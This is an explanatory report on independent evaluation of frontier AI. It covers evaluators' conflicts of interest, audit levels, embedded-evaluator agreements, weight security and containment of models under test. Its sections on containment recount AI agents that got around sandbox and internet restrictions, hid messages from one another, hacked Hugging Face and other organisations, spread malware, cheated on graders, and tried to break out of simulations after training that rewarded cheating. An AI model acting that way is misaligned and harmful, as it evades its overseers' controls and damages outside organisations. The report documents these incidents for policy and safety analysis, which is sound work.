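Apollo Research, a British group that studies whether models deceive their developers, charges developers market rates for evaluations. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company that may make a profit but also has a stated public purpose, though it is often called a non-profit. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* rules out fees that depend on the result, as well as separate grants or investments from the companies it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company may not work on its evaluation. These rules address the most blatant conflicts of interest, but an evaluator that depends on fees still has to consider whether developers will hire it again.

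Large consultancies have more staff and more business ties to AI companies. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a partnership with Accenture to place evaluators inside the company. NPR pointed out that Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to get businesses to adopt its AI tools. Neither company's press release mentioned the possible conflict of interest.

| | Independence | Expertise | Legal powers | Capacity |
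|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institutes | No income from developers, but open to political pressure | Strong in national security, with access to classified knowledge | Strong in the EU; in Britain and the US, testing before release is voluntary | Public budgets, but small specialist teams |
| METR | Donations, with free use of developers' models | Autonomous agents and loss of control | None | More money than it can easily turn into staff |
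| Apollo Research | Fees from developers, under published rules | Deception and hidden aims in models | None | Small |
| Accenture | Fees, and other business with Anthropic | General consulting, with a specialist AI business called Faculty | None | Very large workforce, of whom few are likely to be frontier AI specialists |

### When the developer picks, pays and admits

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) argues that AI evaluators should not depend on the companies they assess. It cites Arthur Andersen, which in the early 2000s earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and overlooked signs of fraud. The paper also points out less obvious financial influences. An evaluator who used to work for a developer may still own shares in it, and one who hopes to work there may hesitate to write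 a damning report.

Evaluators that refuse payment can still have other ties to AI companies, as METR has acknowledged. In one report it disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of AI products "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies". It also disclosed that it shared a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people on the project had close personal relationships with employees of those companies. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, doubts that the field can avoid such ties, because people with the right expertise will usually have met during their careers.

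A company's control over access to its models may matter more than the fee it pays an evaluator, because a donor can replace lost income but only the developer can provide an unreleased model. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate their terms. He wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they should be.

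This does not show that evaluators have falsified anything. METR publicly contradicted Anthropic about how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, and Anthropic later gave METR more access. Less visible harms are more likely. An evaluator may accept a narrower question or less time, or leave out a criticism it cannot fully prove, and a developer may not invite the most critical group back.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

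The best experimental evidence on this conflict comes from Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India. Many factories there must hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. The factory chooses the auditor and pays the fee. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the regulator to test an alternative over two years, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

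The researchers randomly put 233 of 473 factories under new rules. They randomly assigned auditors to these factories and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers revisited a random sample of the factories and repeated the measurements, a procedure known as back-checking. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended partly on how accurate their readings were. The other factories kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

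The old system was largely corrupt. Auditors under the old rules reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but back-checks found that 59% did. The auditors' false readings clustered just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more honest under the new one, so differences in skill or character do not fully explain the improvement. Factories audited under the new rules also cut their pollution, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest factories cut it most.

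The main lesson for AI is that auditors who know how to do an honest audit may not do one if the client controls their income. But the trial changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much random assignment would achieve without back-checks or central pay.

Some of the Gujarat design would be hard to copy for AI. Gujarat had many auditors with similar skills. If only three groups in the world can run a certain biological test, random assignment still gives a developer a one in three chance of getting its favourite. Assigning a group without the right skills would be worse than letting the developer choose. An AI evaluator can also measure only what the developer lets it reach, whereas auditors in Gujarat could put a probe in a chimney.

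Back-checks would also be harder for AI models than for chimneys, because a model's dangerous ability has no agreed true value. Two honest evaluators may get different scores because one wrote better prompts, whereas a second engineer can measure something close to the true level of a chimney's soot at a given moment. A second team could still repeat a sample of the tests on the same version of the model, with the same settings. That would expose invented or carelessly recorded results, but not flaws in the tests' design.

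Finally, the factories cleaned up because the regulator could punish them. Honest reports about an AI model might have much less effect where no authority can act on them.

### Other ways to choose and pay evaluators

Koivula and Tlaie propose a central fund for AI, similar to Gujarat's pool. Each developer would pay in 0.05% of its capital spending on equipment and facilities for general-purpose AI, and the fund would choose and pay the assessors. When they wrote, the largest companies' capital spending ranged from about $19 billion to $100 billion a year, so each would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million. That is close to the average audit fee of a company in the S&P 500, the main index of large American firms.

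An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, would convene the founding members and supply the first money. This would help to start the fund quickly, but if contributions stay voluntary, a company that dislikes an assessment can threaten to stop paying, and the fund's managers will know it. A compulsory levy would be safer. The fund's assessors would also need a right of entry, because developers are not obliged to admit them just because the fund pays them.

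A regulator could instead assign evaluators directly. Developers could then no longer shop around for a lenient one, but the regulator would need enough expertise to match evaluators to models, and a government could use the power to favour a national champion. Whoever chooses the evaluator, accreditation would help, with a recognised body certifying that an evaluator is competent, secure and independent. If the requirements are too expensive to meet, though, accreditation could shut out small research groups and leave the work to consultancies that do other business with developers.

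Koivula and Tlaie would also make assessors who work with a single AI company move on after a set period, as auditors of listed companies in Britain must. Rotation limits cosy relationships, but it also loses knowledge. METR's staff needed weeks to understand Anthropic's internal systems, and a new team would have to start again. Rotating the people but keeping the organisation might be a reasonable compromise while the field is so small.

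### A consortium of developers and evaluators

Gruetzemacher and colleagues wanted to organise the whole field. They complained that evaluators were too few and too alike, that effort was misdirected, that knowledge did not spread, and that competition could cause a race to the bottom. The evaluators then working with frontier developers seemed to study only extreme risks, such as models copying themselves, and to neglect other large harms.

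They proposed an international consortium whose members would include AI developers and third-party evaluators. It would set priorities, delegate evaluations, accredit evaluators and produce standards. It would also help developers coordinate their response when a test revealed a serious danger.

Part of the case for it is simple arithmetic. Suppose there are five developers, ten evaluators and four regulators, and each deals directly with everyone in the other two groups. That makes 5 × 10 + 5 × 4 + 10 × 4 = 110 relationships, each with its own contract or procedure. If they all deal with one central body instead, there are only 19. (These numbers are invented.)

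A central body could also stop each developer from negotiating separately with evaluators who have little bargaining power. But developers would belong to the organisation that accredits their evaluators. Without strict limits on developers' votes and funding, conflicts of interest that now affect individual evaluators could affect the whole consortium. It would work better for sharing methods than for deciding who tests whom. Nobody has created it in the form proposed, although the Network now does some of the work on shared methods among governments.

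### From evaluations to audits

Much of this debate concerns tests of individual models. In an audit, which is broader, outsiders check a developer's claims and practices against a standard. It may cover security, internal use of models and how managers make safety decisions. *Frontier AI Auditing*, written in January 2026 by researchers from AVERI, an institute for AI verification, and colleagues from many other organisations, proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for such audits. These levels indicate how much an outsider can safely conclude from the result, whereas the Access Levels described earlier specify what an evaluator receives.

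AAL-1 is an audit of specific systems over a limited period, in which the auditor relies heavily on information from the company. The paper described it as the highest level then reached in practice and recommended it as the baseline for frontier AI generally. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the whole organisation. The paper set this as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At AAL-3, auditors take fewer of the company's claims on trust. At AAL-4, monitoring is continuous, and auditors can rule out that the company has deceived them about anything important. According to the paper, neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 was technically or organisationally feasible yet.

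The levels would help readers because two reports can use the word "audit" for very different amounts of checking. An AAL-1 audit might find no problem with a company's monitoring because the company described it well. To reach AAL-2, the auditor would need more direct evidence that the monitoring works. METR's recent work at Anthropic has some features of AAL-2, such as access to internal data and interviews, but has covered selected risks and not the whole company.

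The paper also recommended that auditors disclose financial relationships, work on standard terms, and observe waiting periods when they move between audit jobs and industry. Under its proposals, audit findings would expire automatically when a major assumption behind them stopped being true. Company boards, and in some cases regulators, would receive full reports even if the public saw a redacted version. Some contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and other groups that could gain from a larger audit market, but their participation does not mean that they or their employers endorse every claim.

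Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028. The legal duty gives audit firms a reason to hire and train people now, and developers cannot simply decline to be audited. But the duty does not by itself remove the conflict of interest, since the Gujarat factories' auditors lied even though the law required those audits too.

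### The promises of autumn 2026

In September 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company. Sam Altman soon made a similar promise for OpenAI. Later that month, both companies agreed to independent assessment under a voluntary accord with the White House.

Outside reviewers' freedom to publish became a point of dispute. Anthropic and OpenAI had sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic then became more flexible. Under the October agreement, it cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly dispute a redaction without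 revealing the redacted material. Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture remain off limits.

Evaluators in Anthropic's lowest tier, such as SecureBio, still need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the biological and chemical weapons chapter of Anthropic's August report, and Anthropic has said it may expand SecureBio's rights afterwards. A tiered system gives the company and a new evaluator time to build trust, but it also lets the company decide which evaluators can criticise it without permission.

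OpenAI announced its own programme in November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will examine misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) and set its own priorities within that run. Transluce, a research non-profit, will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. The blogger thezvi thought this looked like contract work and cited a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, an offer Goodfire turned down.

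The terms for Apollo Research are the most detailed. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will investigate whether models try to subvert the methods used to control them, and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions and other limits affected its work.

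Conversations with staff are more restricted. Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. Employees whom OpenAI has not approved in advance may still approach Apollo, but Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

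Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that employees help assessors find their blind spots and that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticised OpenAI for often approving the members of assessment teams and choosing which staff they may meet. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

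Some of these limits have a plausible purpose, since an employee may repeat a rumour and a company has a fair interest in correcting it before publication. But OpenAI could get most of that protection from a right to reply to a draft. Advance approval also lets managers find out who has spoken to the assessors.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

That concern became more serious after OpenAI dismissed three safety employees that autumn. The company said they had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information", according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with third-party evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack.

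Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. Balesni feared that this would let the company cut corners on safety out of public view. OpenAI disputed this and said it was committed to embedding outside assessors and was finalising their contracts. It announced the four agreements the following month. Korbak responded that Altman had overpromised when he offered "employee-like access" and that the company wanted to abandon the promise quietly.

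The public evidence does not show which account is right, and both may be partly true. An employee could break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something the evaluator needed to know. The question would then be whether the rule was too strict, which outsiders cannot judge without knowing what the employees shared. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators.

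Koivula and Tlaie's plan includes penalties for companies that retaliate and a protected channel for assessors to report interference. Employees who talk to assessors would need the same protection. A contract between a developer and its evaluator is a poor place for that protection, because the employee is not a party to it and the developer can decline to renew it.

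## Security for model weights and for models under test

Giving evaluators more access carries some risk of leaks, but a developer faces two larger security problems even if it gives outsiders no access. Someone may steal the weights, so the developer has to keep attackers away from the file that stores them. A model under test may also break into computers outside the test, and the developer then has to keep a program that may be very good at hacking inside its test environment. Some measures help with both problems, but a company can handle one well and the other badly.

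### Why theft defeats the other rules

Most of the rules described so far apply to the developer. Evaluators test the developer's model, filters run on the developer's servers, and regulators fine the developer. None of this restrains a thief with a copy of the weights, and the developer can't switch that copy off. A thief who steals the weights before release may have the model before anyone has finished testing it.

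Someone who steals a model's weights needs little else to run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists only the model's architecture, which the thief might infer from the weights, and computing power. It estimates that running a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, while training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million.

Protecting the weights doesn't stop every form of copying. In July 2026, senior US officials accused Chinese companies of "stealing" from American developers by training on the outputs of Claude and ChatGPT, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*. This technique, called distillation, doesn't require the weights. Research know-how is also hard to contain. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that an employee can give some of it away in a short conversation. Weights are easier to guard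 because the file is huge and few people need to copy it.

### Five levels of security

RAND researchers interviewed about 30 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry. They identified 38 ways to steal weights, including cracking passwords, bribing staff and breaking in with weapons. They defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) based on which attackers each level would probably stop.

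| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical measures | Cost in speed and convenience |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, software updates, commercial security products | Small |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, encryption, outside security reviews | Modest, mostly from applying good practice everywhere |
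| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Few people with access, interfaces that resist copying, two independent layers of security | Researchers work with the weights indirectly and need approval for sensitive actions |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers | High, with no unauthorised devices and much less freedom to choose software |
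| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network, protection equal to that for Top Secret material, eight independent layers | Very high, with supervised access for everyone and slower repairs |

The limits on outgoing data work because weights take up so much more space than text. At two bytes each, the weights of Llama 3.1 405B fill about 8.1 × 10<sup>11</sup> bytes. Suppose the hardware allows only 100,000 bytes a second to leave the system (an invented limit). Even a thief who controls all the software would need

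8.1 × 10<sup>11</sup> / 10<sup>5</sup> = 8.1 × 10<sup>6</sup> seconds ≈ 94 days

to copy the weights. Compressing them to a quarter of their size, with some loss of quality, would cut this to about 23 days, which still gives the security team time to notice. But the same connection could carry only about 25,000 tokens of text a second. That might be enough for a research group, but not for a chatbot with millions of users. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought they were incredibly useful and would barely affect legitimate work, while others considered them both ineffective and harmful.

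The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and disagreed more at each higher level. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, and some wanted to cut the number to the low tens. RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet possible in 2024 and would probably require help from national security agencies.

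### Progress since 2024

The most detailed plan for SL5 is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft by a non-profit task force that consulted former government officials and security staff from AI companies. Its threat model is an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The standard would put development, training and internal use of the most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections. The weights would be kept in even more isolated enclaves, each within a single building. Staff would have to move large amounts of data between enclaves by carrying encrypted drives, which might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

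The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. Some of the work has to start years earlier, because companies can't quickly rebuild a data centre or get chip makers to add security features. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, has proposed a national effort to reach the same level in the United States (Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*). RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* concludes that companies could already use proven technology to build secure centres for the narrower purpose of running finished models, although fixed software and limited connections would make them unsuitable for most customers.

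Developers do not publicly state their level on RAND's scale, the speaker acknowledged in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI. Anthropic comes closest to doing so. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that it adopted its own "ASL-3" security standard in May 2025 and released Claude Opus 4 under it. The company's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), says the standard should protect against most attempts by criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and its own employees. It also covers state-sponsored programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques, but not states that develop new attacks. This is roughly SL3, though the company's description is not independent evidence that it has reached that level.

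According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company concluded in April 2026 that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because its Mythos model was valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused work on most new product features. It also gave fewer people and programs standing access to systems that hold weights, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Most teams had met their goals by early summer.

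Outsiders can use a model without authorisation even if nobody steals its weights. That same April, Anthropic learned that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, one of these was Mythos Preview, which they could reach for about two weeks without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic closed the route the day it found out, but it could not have cut off access to stolen weights this way.

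### How models under test reached real systems

Developers usually test models in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what the model can reach. Models are unusually hard to contain during cybersecurity tests, because they run with reduced safeguards and are instructed to attack something. Thousands of runs also give a model many chances to find a mistake in the sandbox.

The best documented failure is the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which AI agents try to turn 898 software vulnerabilities into working attacks. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), some had already got around both restrictions during training in May. They left each other messages and reached the internet through an internal service that supplied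 them with software.

One team noticed some of this in late May. But when the service failed in early July, the leaders handling the problem did not know how much the agents had been communicating. Staff rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages, and resumed the tests. By 8 July the agents had restored the message board and their internet access. Some agents that were stuck on their tasks began looking for answers on other companies' systems. They broke into Hugging Face, ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

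Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI's security monitoring flagged suspicious activity only on 19 July, and its staff linked it to the intrusion the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from OpenAI's technical report that the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings.

The agents' attack on Hugging Face did not improve their scores. Of the tasks discussed on the message board, 93% were among the 198, out of 898, that OpenAI's models had never solved. Most of the agents already had the answers through cheating, but had read online that the grader would also check how they found them. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this.

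OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review more than 141,000 of its own test runs, as PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reported. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The models did not have to break out of the test environment, because an outside partner had mistakenly left it connected to the internet. Their instructions stated that they had no internet access. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code library, and the software reached 15 computer systems, according to InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI* (2026). Two of the affected companies learned of the intrusions from Anthropic. Meta later confirmed that its Muse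 Spark model had breached another company after a similar mistake.

In the British institute's failed test that July, Mythos 5 had permission to use the internet but took a series of actions there that the evaluators had not authorised. A stronger sandbox would not have prevented this. The institute needed to limit what the model could do online and to stop the run if it exceeded those limits.

Anthropic paused external cyber tests of its unreleased models, then resumed them under new rules. By default, evaluators should disconnect the sandbox from everything except the model itself and check this before every test. They should also let the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox. They should confirm that each task has a solution, because models are more likely to exceed the limits of a test when the task is impossible. A monitor should end any run that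 breaks the rules. Evaluators should use the prompt to tell the model not to use the internet, rather than claim that it has no internet access, because a false claim may lead the model to treat real systems as simulated.

### The scientists' letter and the engineering view

On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists published an open letter asking for stricter containment of models that can carry out cyberattacks. The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* reported 463 signatories from 34 countries, and the number had reached 499 by 19 October.

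The signatories want organisations that develop, deploy or test such models to adopt strong containment immediately and, at first, to "default to air gapping", or disconnecting the models from outside networks. An international body would then set standards for safely giving models more access. Companies would have to report containment failures to this body, which would keep a registry that would eventually become public. The signatories argue that voluntary commitments are not enough.

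Air gapping is realistic for many tests, and Anthropic's new rules already come close to it. It would be drastic for models on sale, because customers reach them over the internet and often want them to use websites and other online services. The registry would be easier to start. A public monitor of AI incidents already exists, and the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) is an entry in it, with a summary written by AI. Such a monitor can record breaches that have become news, but it can't force companies to report others.

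Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter. He has argued that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures rather than existential risks from AI (CNA, *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*). Deirdre Mulligan, who studies security at the University of California, Berkeley, thought OpenAI had not built an adequate sandbox and questioned whether passing a test was worth the risk of a model escaping (Conger, *Autonomous Threat*). The letter's signatories partly agree, calling some incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices" (quoted in *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*).

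The engineering view explains the open connections at Anthropic's partner and at Meta well. It explains less about OpenAI, where the models found previously unknown flaws, although better monitoring would probably have caught the models sooner. It also doesn't explain why a model that had reached a stranger's computer went on to attack it. Anthropic blamed its own incidents both on poor operational security and on the models, which pursued a narrow goal recklessly and may have explained away signs that their targets were real.

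Anthropic also has some experimental evidence that training matters. It deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed exercises in which the model could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, this model tried to break out and attack other systems. The same model before that training and several of the company's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. These were simulations by a company studying its own products, so they do not settle what caused the real incidents.

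The disagreement matters less for regulation than it may seem. If the incidents were engineering failures, the usual remedy is an engineering standard, and governments have plenty of experience with those. LeCun's argument is a stronger objection to treating the breaches as evidence that humans are about to lose control of AI than it is to regulation. A standard may still not be enough. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* predicts that robust containment will probably take years to build, while the models' abilities advance much faster.

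### What an international rule could specify

Countries could agree on an outcome, such as keeping weights safe from criminal syndicates, and let each company decide how to achieve it. This leaves room for new technology, but two companies may have very different ideas of what is sufficient. Countries could instead require particular measures, which are easier to check but may distract a company from its actual weaknesses. RAND's levels combine the two approaches by setting a goal for each level and suggesting measures to reach it, though RAND did not intend them as a complete standard.

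A third option is to hire attackers. For SL3, RAND recommended an elite outside team with substantial funding and access to the system's design and code. At SL4, testers would try to extract the weights. The company fails if they succeed, even if its paperwork is in order. A failed attempt is little evidence that the company meets SL5, because no hired team can reproduce a billion-dollar state operation.

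A workable rule would probably set the required level of security according to how dangerous the model is, mandate a short list of measures, and use hired attackers to look for gaps. To contain models under test, the list could include disconnection by default, a check before each test, and a monitor that can stop the run. The rule should also require developers to report theft of the weights even if nobody has yet come to harm, as Anthropic (2026) proposed for frontier developers.

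### Inspecting without learning secrets

An inspector can check much of this without seeing the weights. The company could put a worthless file of the same size in the same storage system, and the inspector could watch a team try to steal it. The inspector could also measure the limit on outgoing data and count the accounts with access to the weights. To check a sandbox, the inspector could run a harmless program that tries to contact an outside computer. Because this test would reveal almost nothing about the model, containment is probably easier to inspect than protection against theft.

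Hardware could help an inspector check what they can't observe directly. In a method called attestation, a chip uses a secret key to sign a record of the software it is running. The inspector compares the record with a list of approved software, without seeing the weights or the data. Somebody trustworthy still has to examine the software before approving it. Thiergart and colleagues found gaps in current chips. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on a separate processor for part of this protection, and manufacturers generally don't promise security against physical attacks. Attestation also can't reveal a second copy of the weights on a machine the inspector doesn't know about.

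Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* proposed that an international body set standards and, over time, develop methods to verify that states enforce them. Countries could make access to their markets depend on compliance. This would give companies a reason to cooperate, but governments may still refuse to let inspectors in.

There are serious reasons to withhold details of a company's defences from foreign inspectors. RAND's two highest security levels, SL4 and SL5, are meant to stop foreign states, and a foreign inspector may work for one. A list of weaknesses in the defences would be extremely useful to an attacker, so RAND recommended keeping sensitive details of the security system secret from SL4 upwards. At SL5, it recommended protection equivalent to that given to Top Secret information, which governments rarely show to foreigners.

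The United States already treats some models as security assets. In June 2026, the Trump administration restricted access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Models Escaped and Hacked a Company in Cybersecurity Test Gone Wrong*. Until 11 October, the administration also blocked American developers from giving Britain's institute early access to models for safety testing. If a close ally had to wait for permission to test a model, inspectors from a rival power would have little chance of seeing how a company guards its weights.

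Leaving inspection to each company's own government would avoid this problem but create another. RAND warned that weights are much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services carry out domestic operations. An inspector from such a government could truthfully certify that the weights were safe from foreign thieves even if that government's intelligence service had a copy.

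## Deciding on release and controlling who gets access

In most of the world, the developer still decides after the tests whether to release the model and to whom. A government that wants a say could give its regulator the power to see the test results, delay the release for a fixed time, attach conditions, or refuse the release.

### Four powers over a release

Suppose tests show that a new model can take over a small company's network without human help. A regulator that can only see the results may warn hospitals and power companies, but the developer can still release the model immediately. If the regulator can delay the release by 30 days, software makers can use that time to fix the flaws the model has found, which makes the model less dangerous. A delay helps only if the danger shrinks in the meantime, so it does little about a model that can explain how to make a pathogen.

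The regulator could let the developer sell the model only to vetted security teams if it has the power to attach conditions. If it has the power to refuse release, it could keep the model off the market until the developer has better evidence.

Officials need to know more to use stronger powers. They can pass on a warning when the evidence is thin, but to refuse a release they need a standard for acceptable risk, and probably one that would survive in court. An understaffed regulator that misses its deadlines will achieve little if developers can go ahead once a delay expires, but it will hold up every model, including the harmless ones, if developers must wait for approval.

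*The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) argued that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight. This goes a little too far, since a warning lets other people protect themselves. But a warning alone gives the developer little reason to delay release when its rivals may be about to release something similar.

### How governments approve medicines

Governments have long been able to refuse new medicines. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) calls this kind of system "approval regulation". The regulator requires a company to test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the company may take the next step. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medicines.

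A company tests a new drug for toxicity first on animals and then, in Phase I, on healthy people. In Phases II and III, it gives the drug to patients to find out whether it is safe for them and works. The company then sends the FDA extensive results, and may not sell the drug until the agency approves it. After approval, the FDA can ask for further studies, change the label or withdraw the drug.

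The tests and the veto reinforce each other. The FDA's standard is probably higher than the drug company's own, so the company does more testing than it otherwise would and follows the methods the FDA prefers. The company also has a long-term reason to behave well, because newer drugs are more profitable than older ones and it will soon need another approval. AI developers replace their leading models much more often than drug companies replace their drugs, so they might feel this pressure even more.

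The United States built its drug approval system slowly and largely in response to disasters, as Salvador recounts in *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving frontier models. In 1937, a liquid medicine for strep throat killed more than 100 people because it contained a poison used as antifreeze. The next year, Congress required companies to submit evidence that new drugs were safe, but gave the FDA only 60 days to reject them. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress extended the deadline to 180 days and required trials of effectiveness as well as safety.

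### Where AI differs from medicine

Carpenter and Ezell list the conditions that make approval work for drugs, and find that frontier AI does not yet meet several of them.

A drug is a particular molecule, so the FDA knows what it has approved and can combine evidence from thousands of patients who took it. By contrast, customers can retrain an AI model or connect it to new tools, which may change how dangerous it is. An AI regulator would have to decide which changes need a new approval, and whether an incident with one version is evidence about another.

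Doctors also know roughly what can go wrong with a drug. They have standard tests for liver damage, for example, and large trials to estimate how often it happens. The worst outcomes people fear from AI have never happened, so nobody can estimate their frequency this way. Testers mostly look for dangers they have already imagined, so their tests can miss serious ones. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, regulators ran stress tests that did not include a large enough fall in house prices.

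Drug trials are hard to hide because companies register them and hospitals take part, whereas AI developers do much of their testing in private. American agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, but no comparable workforce exists for AI. Even the FDA has trouble getting companies to do what they promise after approval. Companies committed to 85 follow-up studies of drugs approved in 2008 and had fulfilled 26 of those commitments five years later.

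Unlike an unapproved drug left on a shelf, an unreleased model can be dangerous if someone steals it or the developer uses it carelessly. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a regulator with power only over release would have been too late to prevent the break-in.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval. They think the main obstacles are enforcement and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk, and that governments could learn to overcome them by starting with lighter rules such as registration and incident reporting. They acknowledge that a severe disaster could happen before governments have learned enough.

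The history of drug regulation offers some encouragement for international rules. European countries long had laxer drug approval than the United States, yet companies did not get American standards lowered. Instead, Europe moved towards the American system, and many observers now consider Europe the stricter of the two. Drugs are an easier case, though, because a badly tested drug mainly harms people in the countries that allow it, while a badly tested model can harm people anywhere.

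### The case for approving models

Salvador is more optimistic. Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, so a regulator would have a manageable number of applicants. Developers build models in a fairly standard sequence, which gives the regulator natural points to intervene. The companies know much more about their models than the public does, and an approval process forces them to share that knowledge. Governments also already have a national security reason to be involved during development, because someone could steal the weights before release.

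The process would resemble how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies a new type of aircraft. A developer would need a training authorisation for any model above a large compute threshold. To get one, it would describe the model, estimate how its abilities would develop and show that agreed security measures were in place. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment to meet each one. If the finished model passed, the regulator would issue a document stating where and how the developer could deploy it, and which safety measures had to continue.

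Authorisation before training addresses much of Carpenter and Ezell's objection about models that are trained but not released. It does not solve the problem of measuring safety. Engineers can specify what an aircraft wing must withstand, but nobody can yet list all the tests that would show a frontier model to be safe. Salvador counts the list of requirements and the design of reliable experiments among the five main challenges. The other three are secret use inside the company, compute thresholds that cover the wrong models, and the burden on American innovation.

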